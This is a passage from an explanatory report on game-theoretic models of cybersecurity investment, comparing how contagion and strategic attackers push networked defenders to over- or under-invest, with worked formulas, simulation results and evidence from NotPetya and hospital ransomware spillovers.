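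*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) models an infection that starts at one party and spreads through all the connected parties that are not immune. Each party chooses its coverage, which is the probability that it is immune to infection, whether directly from the attack or through the network. With everyone else's coverage held fixed, a party always chooses less than would be best for everyone. But if one party protects too little, its neighbours face more risk and protect more, and in an irregular network they may protect more than they should.

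Acemoglu and colleagues open with an example of a star network, in which one central computer is linked to four outer ones and the attack is random. They report an equilibrium in which the outer computers have coverage of 1 and the centre only 0.2, while at the optimum the centre has 1 and the outer ones 0.2. Expected infections would then be 0.16 in equilibrium and 0.64 at the optimum, so separate owners would be more secure than is optimal. The example seems to be mistaken, because full coverage is not an outer owner's best choice. Under the paper's cost function, an outer owner with full coverage has a total expected cost of 0.314, but could reduce it to 0.291 by cutting its coverage to about 0.45.

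The mechanism does work on the same star with a simpler cost function, where coverage of *q* costs ½*q*² and an infection costs 1. The equilibrium and the optimum are as follows.

| | Centre's coverage | Each outer computer's coverage | Total coverage | Spending on protection | Expected infections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.70 | 0.37 | 2.19 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
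| Social optimum | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.22 |

The centre under-invests because most of the benefit of its protection goes to the outer computers, which respond by buying nearly twice the optimal amount of coverage. Total coverage is higher than at the optimum, but more infections occur because too little of the coverage is at the centre, where it prevents the most infections. Spending is slightly lower than at the optimum because the centre does not buy its last units of coverage, which are the most expensive. Whether the defenders over-invest therefore depends on whether one measures coverage, spending or safety.

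Acemoglu and colleagues prove that expected infections are at least as high in equilibrium as at the optimum under two conditions:

- The cost of protection must rise steeply enough. Formally, the marginal cost of coverage multiplied by (1 − *q*) must increase with *q*. A party that faces more risk then buys more protection, but never so much that it ends up safer than before.
- The network must have a suitable shape. It can be a tree, meaning that it has no loops, or a set of symmetric groups joined to each other in a tree. It can also be symmetric, with every party equally likely to occupy any position. A similar result holds approximately for large networks that rarely contain loops near any given party.

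The theorem concerns infections, so some parties may still protect more than they should. Acemoglu and colleagues also show, without the first condition, that if all parties in a symmetric network choose the same coverage in equilibrium, that coverage is never above the optimum.

A strategic attacker gives defenders another reason to over-invest, even when both conditions hold. In one example from Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, two linked computers would ideally each have coverage of 0.63, but their owners choose more because each hopes to divert the attacker to the other. If the targeting cost is high enough, defenders under-invest again. The abstract of the version published in 2016 mentions over-investment only in connection with a strategic attacker.

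### A forest with many owners

*Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011) is an early study that keeps the system fixed and varies only the number of owners. The system is a forest on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into equal squares among 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 16,384 owners, at which point each owner has one cell. Each owner decides which of its cells to plant. Lightning strikes one cell at random, and in some versions it usually strikes near one corner. If the cell has a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. Welfare is the expected number of surviving trees minus the cost of planting.

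Protection here means leaving cells empty as firebreaks. An owner that plants a tree gains the tree but may give a fire a path to its neighbours' land, so one would expect owners to plant too densely, and more so as their number grows. The optimal layouts and the equilibria are too complex to calculate exactly, so Vorobeychik and colleagues approximated them by repeatedly improving each owner's layout while holding the others fixed.

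Welfare fell as the number of owners grew. When planting was free, the loss was small below 256 owners and steep beyond that. With 4,096 owners, each holding one cell, almost nothing survived, because nearly every owner planted and any lightning strike burned nearly the whole forest. When planting was costly, welfare fell less sharply.

Contrary to expectation, tree density fell as the number of owners rose to 1,024, and it was generally above the optimum only with 4,096 or more. A single owner concentrates its firebreaks in the corner where lightning is likely. With 16 owners, those far from that corner cannot rely on the owners near it, who plant too much, so they build firebreaks around their own land. As in the star, some owners protect more because others protect less. Much of this extra protection is in places that a single owner would leave planted. A moderate number of owners therefore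 sets aside too much land for protection, and only a very large number sets aside too little.

These extra firebreaks had one advantage, which appeared when Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to a random place without letting the owners replant. The single owner's layout, which suited the original lightning, did badly. Layouts with between 16 and 1,024 owners lost much less, because their firebreaks were spread across the whole grid. Below 256 owners, welfare under the original lightning also stayed fairly close to the optimum. A moderate split could therefore be a reasonable choice if nobody knows where the next hazard will strike. In the model, however, fire always passes between neighbouring trees, and owners never talk to each other or make agreements.

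### Spread between real organisations

In the models, one organisation's failure harms others. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, measured this kind of harm after NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017. It entered through Ukrainian tax software and spread through the internal networks of multinational firms with Ukrainian subsidiaries. Most of the firms hit outside Ukraine were accidental victims, so for them NotPetya was closer to a random hazard than a targeted attack.

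Crosignani and colleagues identified eight large listed firms that the program hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and 233 of their customers. They compared the change in these customers' profits with the change at firms of similar size in the same industry and country whose suppliers were not hit. The customers' annual operating profit, as a share of total assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. The directly hit firms reported losses of $1.8 billion, while the customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, about four times as much.

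Measured in money, the exposure *D* in this case was about 5, so a firm that considered only its own loss would have ignored four fifths of the damage. NotPetya was the most damaging cyberattack on record at the time, and most breaches spread much less. Since *D* should be an average over all breaches, this figure does not mean that firms in general should spend five times as much on security. The study also did not measure how much the firms had invested beforehand. Affected customers were more likely to end their relationship with a supplier that had been hit, which gives firms that foresee this a reason to protect their customers.

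Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the hit firms' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Customers with five or more suppliers in the same industry as the hit firm suffered no drop in profits. Exposure therefore depends partly on what potential victims do. The airline and document-sharing models omit this because they assume that parties can do nothing about damage that starts elsewhere.

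Newer evidence from banking supports this. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) studies an attack that took a bank technology provider offline for several days. Its client banks had trouble sending payments through it, but contingency plans at the banks and the provider cut the effect by more than half.

Damage can also spread without any technical or commercial link. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a healthcare organisation that was under a month-long ransomware attack. The attack did not affect the two departments' own systems, but they received more patients and ambulances, waiting times grew, and more people left without being seen. A hospital has little financial reason to consider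 longer waits at nearby hospitals when it decides how much to spend on security.

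## Both forces together: where over-investment turns into under-investment

Protecting a target usually diverts attacks and limits contagion at the same time. In 2016, intruders stole thousands of emails from the US Democratic National Committee and leaked them, exposing the people who had written to it. Better protection would have kept those people's messages private, but it might also have sent the intruders to another organisation. Supply chains have the same problem. Simon and Omar (2020) point out in *Cybersecurity investments in the supply chain* that an attack on a supplier can leak a retailer's customer data, and the supplier pays the whole cost of its own security.

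De Witte and colleagues combine both effects in one model. They take the document-sharing model, in which defenders always under-invest against a random attack, and let the attacker see the coverage and respond to it. The solution is a short formula, so one can calculate the exposure at which over-investment turns into under-investment.

### An attacker who pays for precision

The set-up is otherwise the same. Each of *m* defenders has one target and one confidential document, and a target stores *D* documents on average. A defender loses 1 if a thief obtains its document anywhere, and pays ½*αq*² for coverage of *q*.

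The defenders choose their coverage first. The attacker then chooses the probability of striking each target, and these probabilities must add up to 1. It gains 1 for every document stolen, and striking a target with probability *a* costs it ½*ωa*², so concentrating the attack costs more than spreading it evenly. With 12 targets and a targeting cost *ω* of 10, an even spread costs the attacker about 0.4, while a certain strike on one target costs 5, the value of five documents. If *ω* is 1, these costs are about 0.04 and 0.5.

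If every target has the same exposure, the attacker's best choice is to strike a target with probability

*a* = 1/*m* − (*D*/*ω*) × (*q* − average *q*),

provided that this is not negative for any target. A defender with average coverage faces an even share of the risk, and each extra bit of coverage lowers its share in proportion to *D*/*ω*. Suppose that there are 12 targets, *D* is 3 and one target has 0.02 more coverage than the average. If *ω* is 10, its chance of being attacked falls from 8.3 to 7.7 per cent. If *ω* is 1, it falls to 2.3 per cent. The attacker also responds more strongly when *D* is larger, because a bigger haul justifies more effort in choosing the weakest target.

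### What a defender gains from more coverage

Suppose all the defenders have coverage *q* and one considers raising its own by a small amount *δ*. It would gain in two ways.

First, an attack on its target is more likely to fail. The attack comes with probability 1/*m*, so this saves *δ*/*m*, as it does when the attack is random.

Second, part of the attack moves to other targets. An attack succeeds with probability 1 − *q* at any target. At the defender's own target, a successful attack always takes its document. Elsewhere, it takes the document only if a copy is stored there, which happens with average probability *P*. Diverting an attack therefore reduces the defender's expected loss by only (1 − *q*)(1 − *P*). If the documents are shared with everybody, *P* is 1 and diversion does not reduce the loss at all.

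The exposure is *D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*P*, so the second saving can be written as (1 − *q*) × *D*(*m* − *D*)/(*ωm*) for each unit of extra coverage. The extra coverage costs *αq* per unit. The defender stops raising its coverage when

*αq* = 1/*m* + (1 − *q*) × *D*(*m* − *D*)/(*ωm*),

which gives the equilibrium

*q* = ((*m* − *D*)*D* + *ω*) / ((*m* − *D*)*D* + *αmω*).

The social optimum is *D*/(*αm*), the same as for a random attack. A single decision-maker would cover all the targets equally, which gives an attacker no reason to prefer any of them. Uneven coverage with the same average would be worse, because the attacker would be more likely to attack the weaker targets and the quadratic cost of protection would be higher. In the weakest-target game of Grossklags and colleagues, by contrast, a planner would leave one player exposed, partly because equal protection in that game leads to an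 attack on everyone at once, whereas here there is only one attack however the coverage is distributed.

The competition between two defenders settles in an example from de Witte's (2015) master's thesis, *Network games, information spread and endogenous security*, where the model first appeared. Each defender's document reaches the other with probability 0.5, *α* is 1 and *ω* is 2, so each defender's best coverage is 11/28 plus 9/28 of the other's. If one raises its coverage by 0.1, the other raises its own by about 0.03, the first then adds about 0.01, and the responses keep shrinking until both coverages settle at 11/19, or about 0.58. The rivalry between defenders of unconnected targets, who face an attacker with no targeting cost, does not settle in this way.

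The optimum in this example is 0.75, so the two defenders under-invest, but by less than they would against a random attack, when each would choose 0.5. Their total cost is 0.967, compared with 1 for a random attack and 0.938 at the optimum. Each invests more to push the attack onto the other. Neither succeeds, but the extra coverage also protects the other's document. If the probability of sharing is only 0.1, the same rivalry makes them over-invest, choosing 0.60 when 0.55 would be best.

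De Witte also considers two defenders facing an attacker with no targeting cost and concludes that no equilibrium exists, even if the defenders choose their coverage at random. But the proof assumes that they draw from the whole range between 0 and 1. If *α* is above 1 and sharing is not certain, there is an equilibrium in which each defender draws its coverage from a narrower range starting at 1/*α*. The problem with precise attackers is therefore that no fixed level of coverage is stable, which is also true when targets are unconnected.

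### Why investment rises before it falls

The table gives the formulas' results for 12 targets with *α* = 1.

| Exposure (*D*) | Social optimum | Equilibrium, random attack | Equilibrium, *ω* = 10 | Equilibrium, *ω* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

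Optimal coverage rises steadily with exposure. Equilibrium coverage depends on the product *D*(*m* − *D*), so it rises until *D* is half of *m* and then falls. The factor *D* represents how much the attacker wants to find the weakest target, which grows with the number of documents each target stores. The factor *m* − *D* represents what a defender gains when the attack lands elsewhere, which shrinks as more copies of its document circulate.

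De Witte's thesis illustrates this with an arsonist who can try to set fire to one house a day. If the houses are a kilometre apart, the fire will not spread, and the arsonist has little reason to choose carefully. At a hundred metres, a fire may reach other houses, so the arsonist chooses more carefully and the owners compete harder to avoid being chosen. If the houses are a metre apart, they will all burn whichever one the arsonist lights, so an owner gains nothing by sending the arsonist next door.

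At both ends of the table, the results match the simpler models. If *D* is 1, nothing spreads and the defenders protect too much. If *D* is 12, diversion is useless, so defenders choose the same coverage against a strategic attacker as against a random one, which is a twelfth of the optimum. In between, defenders always invest more against a strategic attacker than against a random one, but they still under-invest where a breach would do the most damage.

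### The turning point

Coverage in equilibrium equals the optimum when

*D*(*m* − *D*)(*αm* − *D*) = *αmω*(*D* − 1).

Defenders over-invest below that exposure and under-invest above it. There is only one such point. Dividing both sides by *D* leaves (*m* − *D*)(*αm* − *D*) on the left, which falls as *D* rises, and *αmω*(1 − 1/*D*) on the right, which rises. The left side is larger at *D* = 1 and the right side at *D* = *m*, so they cross exactly once. The 2019 paper guarantees a single crossing only under an extra condition, but de Witte's earlier thesis uses this argument to prove it in general, including for other cost functions.

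For 12 targets with *α* = 1, the turning point is near *D* = 8.7 if *ω* is 1 and near *D* = 3.0 if *ω* is 10. Under-investment starts at a lower *D* when the attacker is less precise, because extra coverage then diverts fewer attacks. As *ω* grows without limit, the turning point falls towards *D* = 1. In that limit, the defenders under-invest whenever there is any interdependence, as they do against a random attack.

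More expensive protection has the opposite effect. If *α* doubles to 2 while *ω* stays at 10, the turning point moves from 3.0 to about 3.6. Defenders buy less coverage, but the optimal level falls further. When coverage is low, an attack nearly always succeeds, so a defender gains more by diverting it elsewhere.

The shape of the network matters only through *D*, as long as every target has an equivalent position. De Witte and colleagues compare three networks of five targets with *α* = *ω* = 1:

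- In a complete network, every target has a link to every other. Investment peaks when *p* is about 0.22, and over-investment turns into under-investment when *p* is about 0.3.
- In a ring, each target has links to two neighbours, so documents travel less far. The same formulas put the peak at about 0.45 and the turning point at about 0.57.
- In a star, one central target has links to the four others, which have no links among themselves. The positions are not equivalent, so the formulas do not apply, but the defenders' and the planner's conditions can still be solved numerically. The centre begins to under-invest when *p* is about 0.62 and the outer targets when it is about 0.68.

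Over-investment turns into under-investment at an exposure of about 3.15 in both the complete network and the ring, but documents in the ring need a much higher *p* to reach that exposure. In the star, the centre switches first because more documents pass through it. This is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on symmetry, although a star of five targets is a small test. De Witte's thesis reports similar simulations for two irregular networks of four targets, also without a proof.

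Whether a large system over-invests or under-invests depends on whether exposure grows with the number of targets. In a long ring with *p* = 0.5, *D* never exceeds 3, however many targets there are. With *α* = *ω* = 1, optimal coverage falls towards zero as the ring grows, because each target becomes less likely to be attacked, but equilibrium coverage approaches 0.75. In a large complete network, nearly every document reaches every target, so optimal coverage approaches 1 and equilibrium coverage falls towards zero. With 100 targets and these costs, over-investment turns into under-investment at an exposure of about 90.

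That result depends on the attacker being precise. The model keeps *ω* fixed as the system grows, so choosing one victim out of 100 takes no more effort than choosing one out of five. If finding the weakest target takes more effort when there are more targets, *ω* should rise with *m* and the turning point would come much sooner. With 100 targets and *ω* = 100, the turning point comes at an exposure of about 7.

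### Separate groups of targets

A system may also consist of several groups with no spread between them, such as firms that each share documents only internally. De Witte's thesis finds that equilibrium coverage in such systems never falls as sharing increases. Even if every document reaches everyone in a group, a defender still gains when the attacker chooses another group.

The thesis plots an example with four groups of four defenders, in which *α* and *ω* are both 2. If every document is shared throughout its group, *D* is 4 and the best coverage is 0.125. The defenders choose 0.45, so they over-invest heavily even though a breach reveals everything within the group. Whether they over-invest depends on how much of the whole system a breach reaches, and here it reaches only a quarter.

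The thesis also considers an attacker who can choose the group but not the person within it, like a criminal who writes a fraudulent email for the customers of one bank. A defender's coverage then diverts attacks only by raising its group's average, so the other members share the benefit. In the same example, defenders choose coverage of 0.18, still above the optimum, whereas they would choose 0.03 against a random attack. Being able to distinguish between groups is therefore enough for the attacker to cause over-investment in this case, but much less than if the attacker could choose individuals.

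### Where the models disagree

The evidence for a turning point is weaker than the evidence for the two forces behind it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that defenders always over-invest when a strategic attacker faces a symmetric random network and the cost functions meet certain conditions, so their model has no turning point in that case. In other cases, a high targeting cost leads to under-investment.

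In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, coverage also stops damage that arrives through the network, which it does not do in the document model. The document model therefore describes stolen information well, but it describes poorly a virus that a well-protected computer would stop. In an earlier model by Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, which de Witte and colleagues cite as consistent with theirs, over-investment also prevails in networks with few links.

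Both models give every target its own defender, so neither shows what happens when two, four or six defenders share a fixed system.

### Dividing twelve targets among fewer defenders

The document model can be extended to answer that question. The calculation below, worked out for this report, keeps de Witte and colleagues' costs and attacker but divides the *m* targets equally among *n* defenders, so each has *k* = *m*/*n*. To keep the system symmetric, suppose any document reaches any other target with the same probability *P*, whoever owns the two targets. The exposure is then *D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*P*, which splitting the system does not change.

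On average, a breach of one of a defender's own targets exposes 1 + (*k* − 1)*P* of that defender's documents, while a breach of another defender's target exposes *kP* of them. The difference is 1 − *P*, however many targets the defender has.

Raising the coverage of one target again has two benefits. An attack on it is more likely to fail, which protects all the defender's documents stored there. For each unit of coverage this is worth

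*A* = (1 − *P*)/*m* + *P*/*n*.

The extra coverage also moves part of the attack to other targets. Some of those belong to the same defender, which gains nothing from the move. Only the share 1 − 1/*n* of the system belongs to others, so the benefit of diversion is (1 − *q*) × *B*, where

*B* = (1 − 1/*n*) × (*D*/*ω*) × (1 − *P*).

The defender balances these benefits against the cost of coverage, so *αq* = *A* + (1 − *q*)*B*, which gives

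*q* = (*A* + *B*)/(*α* + *B*).

With one defender, *B* is zero and *A* is *D*/*m*, so the formula gives the social optimum. With *n* = *m*, it gives the published equilibrium. Adding defenders lowers *A*, because each defender takes less of the contagion spillover into account, and raises *B*, because other defenders own more of the system.

The next table shows the result for 12 targets with *α* = 1 and *ω* = 10. The exposure is 2.1 if *P* is 0.1 and 9.8 if *P* is 0.8.

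| Defenders (*n*) | Coverage, *P* = 0.1 | Price of anarchy, *P* = 0.1 | Coverage, *P* = 0.8 | Price of anarchy, *P* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optimum) | 0.175 | 1 | 0.817 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 1.002 | 0.469 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.208 | 1.003 | 0.366 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 1.004 | 0.317 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 1.005 | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 0.219 | 1.006 | 0.223 | 1.36 |

Splitting leads to over-investment when interdependence is weak and to under-investment when it is strong. In both cases, each further split moves coverage further from the optimum, but by less each time. At *P* = 0.8, dividing the system between two defenders produces almost 60 per cent of the shortfall that twelve defenders would.

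Twelve separate defenders choose almost the same coverage in the two systems, 0.219 and 0.223, although the second system needs almost five times as much coverage as the first. The exposures, 2.1 and 9.8, are almost equally far from 6, half the number of targets, so the product *D*(*m* − *D*) is nearly the same. Someone who saw only how much the defenders spent could not tell whether it was too much or too little.

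### Interdependence decides the direction

The direction of the error does not depend on the number of defenders. Suppose that coverage is at the optimum, *q*\*, and that a single owner's system is now divided among *n* defenders. Each of them stops counting the benefit to the others' documents, which is worth *P*(1 − 1/*n*) for each unit of coverage. Each also starts to count the gain from sending attacks to the others, which is worth (1 − *q*\*)(*D*/*ω*)(1 − *P*)(1 − 1/*n*). Both amounts contain the factor 1 − 1/*n*, so it cancels when they are compared. The defenders under-invest if

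*P* > (1 − *q*\*) × (*D*/*ω*) × (1 − *P*)

and over-invest if the inequality runs the other way. This is the same turning point as before, written in terms of *P*. With 12 targets and *α* = 1, it is at *P* = 0.18 if *ω* is 10 and at *P* = 0.70 if *ω* is 1, whether there are two defenders or twelve.

A moderate split therefore never does worse than a complete one in this symmetric system, as long as the formula describes an equilibrium. In the simulations of Lou and colleagues, a moderate split sometimes does do worse, so the cause must be something the formula leaves out. Several features of their simulations could be responsible. Some of the networks are not symmetric, and a defender's targets may lie close together, which makes damage more likely to reach that defender's own targets than those of others. The defenders also pay a constant price for coverage, and the attacker can choose a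 target at no cost.

### How much the error costs

At a common coverage of *q*, the system's total cost is (1 − *q*)*D* + ½*αmq*². It exceeds the lowest possible cost by

(*αm*/2) × (*q* − *q*\*)²,

so small errors cost very little, and an error twice as large costs four times as much. Too much and too little coverage cost the same if they miss the optimum by the same distance.

In the table, over-investment wastes at most 0.6 per cent of total cost, while under-investment wastes up to 36 per cent, because the targeting cost is high. If *ω* is 1 instead of 10, twelve defenders choose coverage of about 0.66 at *P* = 0.1, which is far above the optimum of 0.175 and raises total cost by 75 per cent. At *P* = 0.8 they choose about 0.67, which is below the optimum of 0.817 but raises total cost by only 2 per cent.

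| Attack | Price of anarchy with 12 defenders, *P* = 0.1 | Price of anarchy with 12 defenders, *P* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, *ω* = 1 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Strategic, *ω* = 10 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| Random | 1.03 | 1.56 |

When the attacker is precise, splitting decisions among defenders is very wasteful if spillovers are small but almost harmless if they are large. With large spillovers, defenders would otherwise invest too little because they ignore the benefit to others, but their attempts to push the attack onto each other make up nearly all of the shortfall. This is a coincidence that depends on the strength of the rivalry matching the size of the spillover at those values. At the turning point the two forces cancel exactly, and separate defenders choose the social optimum without coordinating.

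These percentages also depend on the quadratic cost of protection, which makes the first units of coverage nearly free and the last ones expensive. If every unit cost the same, as in the models of unconnected targets, small excesses in coverage would cost proportionally more.

### When a defender would rather lower its guard

The formula for *q* shows only that no defender would gain by protecting its targets slightly more or slightly less. A defender might still gain from a large change when there are few defenders and the attacker is precise.

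With two defenders who have six targets each, *ω* = 1 and *P* = 0.1, the formula gives coverage of 0.55. Each defender pays 0.91 for protection and expects to lose 0.47 of a document, for a total of 1.38. If one defender cuts its coverage to 0.25, the attacker strikes only that defender's targets, and the defender's expected loss rises to 1.13. But its protection now costs only 0.19, so its total cost falls to 1.31. It does better by accepting the attack than by paying to avoid it, so coverage of 0.55 is not an equilibrium.

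The proof by de Witte and colleagues that an equilibrium exists does not rule this out, because it assumes a fixed set of targets the attacker might strike. In this example, one defender's decision takes the other's six targets out of danger altogether. The same problem arises with unconnected targets when each defender has many.

Defenders are less tempted to accept the attack when they hold fewer targets. With four defenders of three targets each, and the same *ω* and *P*, accepting the attack would cost a defender at least 0.96, while keeping the coverage in the formula costs 0.79. Defenders are also less tempted when the attacker is less precise, because cutting coverage then saves less compared with the attacks it draws. None of the defenders in the table for *ω* = 10 would gain by cutting or raising the coverage of all its targets together.

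When the attacker is precise, the formula is least reliable for a system divided among two or three large defenders. Such a system may have no stable level of coverage, and analysts have to compute the defenders' behaviour numerically, either as an approximate equilibrium or as one in which defenders choose their coverage at random.

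## Simulated networks: when a moderate split does worse than a complete one

Lou and colleagues computed the defenders' behaviour numerically for networks of 64 targets, dividing each network among one to 64 defenders. In their simulations, a moderate number of defenders sometimes protects a network much worse than 64 defenders do, a reversal that the symmetric formulas cannot produce.

### What a breach costs each owner

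Each defender in the simulations owns several targets, pays a constant price for coverage and counts only the losses on its own targets. There is one attack. If it succeeds, damage has one chance to cross each link, with probability *p*.

Suppose four substations stand in a row, each worth 1 to its owner. A owns the first two, B owns the last two, and *p* is 0.5.

| Substation breached | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Total |
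|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A's) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| 2 (A's) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 (B's) | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 (B's) | 0.375 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will strike one of the two middle substations. A breach causes damage of 2.25 in the middle and 1.875 at the end, so the end substations become equally attractive only when both middle ones have coverage of one sixth.

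These losses do not depend on how well the other substations are guarded, because Lou and colleagues assume that protection matters only at the target the attacker strikes. They took this assumption from Letchford and Vorobeychik's *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*. If the attacker breaches substation 1, the damage still spreads to substation 2 half the time, even if substation 2 is guarded. Letchford and Vorobeychik defend the assumption on the grounds that computer security is often directed at outside threats, so an intruder who has entered one machine finds it much easier to enter others on the same network. Similarly, the airlines that cannot screen transferred bags remain exposed to dangerous bags that other airlines let through.

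The assumption also makes the calculation manageable, because it requires only one number for each target and owner. Otherwise, the damage from an attack would depend on the protection of all 64 targets at once. The numbers come from simulations in which the computer randomly chooses which links will carry damage, and everything connected to the breached target through those links is lost. Letchford and Vorobeychik averaged 10,000 such runs for each network in their own experiments and found that 1,000 would have been enough.

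### Who gets the benefit of a tie

Targets often end up equally attractive to the attacker, so the result depends heavily on what defenders believe the attacker will do in a tie. The usual convention is that the attacker picks the tied target the defender prefers, and the solution based on it is called the *Strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. Lou and colleagues use an example with two defenders to show how this solution fails. Each defender has one target worth 1, can protect it at a tiny cost, and places no value on the other's target.

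If neither target is protected, each defender expects the attacker to strike the other defender's target and sees no reason to pay for a guard. But the attacker will certainly strike one of them, and its defender could have avoided the loss with a little coverage.

Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford (2014), in *Multi-Defender security games on networks*, showed that this convention can cause significant under-investment solely because it assumes a single defender. When they used a different solution concept and let damage spread between targets, defenders tended to protect too much, even when protection brought others significant benefits. Any finding of under-investment among several defenders therefore has to come from a model without this convention.

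The later simulations meet that condition. Lou and colleagues let the attacker choose at random among equally attractive targets, and they call the result an *Average-case Stackelberg equilibrium*. All the defenders then have the same expectations about the attacker. In the two-target example, each defender expects to be attacked half the time if neither target is protected, so each has a reason to raise its coverage slightly above the other's. Both defenders end up protecting their targets fully.

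Gan and colleagues used a third rule, in which each defender expects the attacker to pick the tied target that is worst for that defender. Their game is also more general in that any defender can protect any target. An exact equilibrium may not exist, because a defender's payoff jumps when the attacker switches targets. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

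Approximate equilibria always exist if every defender would rather see any attack fail than succeed, and Gan and colleagues give a fast method for finding the limit of these equilibria as *ε* shrinks. Their proof starts from coverage that leaves the attacker indifferent among all the targets that have any protection. One defender then removes a tiny amount of coverage from a carefully chosen target, so that the attacker strictly prefers it. No defender can redirect the attacker to a target that the defender would rather see attacked, and the small reduction in coverage does almost no harm.

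This guarantee does not extend to the simulated networks. Defenders in the game of Gan and colleagues have a fixed number of free guards, so they never save money by dismissing any. When defenders pay for coverage, they can gain by giving it up, and even the best approximate equilibrium may have a large *ε*. With 64 unconnected targets and two defenders, *ε* was about a quarter of each defender's cost.

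Later work on computing equilibria has mostly dealt with other complications. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023), each defender assigns patrols that cover several targets. Such patrols can eliminate equilibria even in quite restricted games. An equilibrium exists if a patrol may always skip some of its stops, and with two defenders a computer can find it in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. *Open problem* (2026) describes an apparently fast method for finding equilibria in a class of simple security games with private information, but nobody has proved that it is always fast.

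### Searching for an equilibrium

Lou and colleagues needed a method that could handle up to 64 defenders. They first worked out one defender's best response, which is the coverage that serves it best if the others keep theirs the same.

A defender's best choice is hard to calculate because that choice determines which targets the attacker will find most attractive. Lou and colleagues gave each target a yes-or-no variable for whether it is among the attacker's best choices, and their program searches for these variables and the coverage levels together. A target can be marked yes only if no other target would give the attacker more. The defender's expected loss is the average loss over all the targets marked yes, and the program minimises that loss plus the cost of protection. Problems with linear formulas and some yes-or-no variables are called *mixed-integer linear programs*, and standard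 software can solve them.

Computers cannot reliably tell whether two calculated numbers are exactly equal, so the program treats targets as tied if their calculated values differ by less than a small tolerance. Lou and colleagues argue that a real attacker would also ignore tiny differences. But with this tolerance, a defender can no longer divert an attack at practically no cost, as it can in the theorems for unconnected targets.

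In the second step, the defenders repeatedly take turns adopting their best response to the others' current coverage. If this process reaches an equilibrium, it stays there, but it may also cycle, as it would with two defenders of 32 unconnected targets each. Lou and colleagues therefore ran it many times from random starting points, and also from no protection anywhere and full protection everywhere. Their prediction is the set of choices with the smallest *ε* found in the whole search.

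Lou and colleagues compared repeated best response with random restarts against four alternatives, including random search and *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse step early on to avoid getting stuck. Each method had 1,000 iterations. Repeated best response found the smallest *ε* both with two defenders of ten targets and with five defenders of twenty. These test games were much smaller than the later networks, and damage did not spread in them, so the comparison does not show how close the method comes to an equilibrium with 64 connected targets. Lou and colleagues do not report *ε* for those networks.

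### The experiment

The main experiment used three kinds of artificial network, each with 64 targets:

- In a grid, each target has links only to its immediate neighbours.
- In an Erdős–Rényi network, every pair of targets has the same chance of a link.
- In a preferential-attachment network, targets join one at a time and tend to link to those that already have many links, which creates a few well-connected hubs.

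Lou and colleagues ran 40 samples for each combination of settings. For the second and third kinds of network, they used the Metis software to divide the targets among defenders so that as few links as possible ran between different defenders' targets. They expected real organisations to be arranged in a similar way, because running closely connected equipment together is efficient.

They then varied *p* and the number of defenders, and recorded the average coverage and the *social welfare* in each case. Social welfare is the sum of all the defenders' payoffs and is highest at the social optimum. They also varied the cost of protection but did not plot the results, because raising it had roughly the same effect as lowering *p*.

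When spread was weak, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.3, the first splits made almost no difference to welfare. Once there were enough defenders, welfare fell sharply, and it was worst with one defender per target. The fall began with fewer defenders in the grid than in the other two networks. Lou and colleagues suggest that this is because the grid offers fewer opportunities to separate defenders' targets cleanly. Vorobeychik and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in a simulated forest with many owners.

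The loss came mainly from over-investment. When spread is weak, the optimum involves little protection, and in one grid with *p* = 0.1 it involves none. Coverage rose with the number of defenders, until every target in that grid had full protection. Defenders were racing to divert the attacker, as they do when targets are unconnected. In networks other than the grid, over-investment was slight until the network had been divided very finely.

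When spread was strong enough (high *p*), by contrast, welfare in all three kinds of network fell and then recovered as the number of defenders increased. The main problem was under-investment, which could be severe with a moderate number of defenders. With one defender per target, investment was often much closer to the optimum, and welfare was nearly optimal.

The three kinds of network gave almost the same results when every target had its own defender, but very different results at every other level of decentralisation.

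### Real power networks

Lou and colleagues repeated the analysis on parts of three real power networks. These behaved most like the grid, even though researchers designed preferential-attachment networks partly to imitate real ones. Over-investment dominated even when *p* was fairly high, but only when there were many defenders. Most levels of decentralisation gave nearly optimal welfare, and splitting did less harm in the power networks than in the grid.

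A likely reason is that damage does not travel far in a sparse network, even when it crosses each link easily, as in the ring that de Witte and colleagues studied. Lou and colleagues describe small chains of targets in the power networks, and a breach at the end of a chain would have to cross several links to reach the rest. Defenders did still under-invest, clearly so in one of Lou and colleagues' illustrations, a power network with *p* = 0.7 and four defenders.

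The result for power networks is reassuring for the application that motivated the research, but it rests on three fragments of real grids. The model also assumes that a blackout spreads from neighbour to neighbour with a fixed probability. Real electrical failures can jump, because when a line fails its power shifts to other lines, which may be far away.

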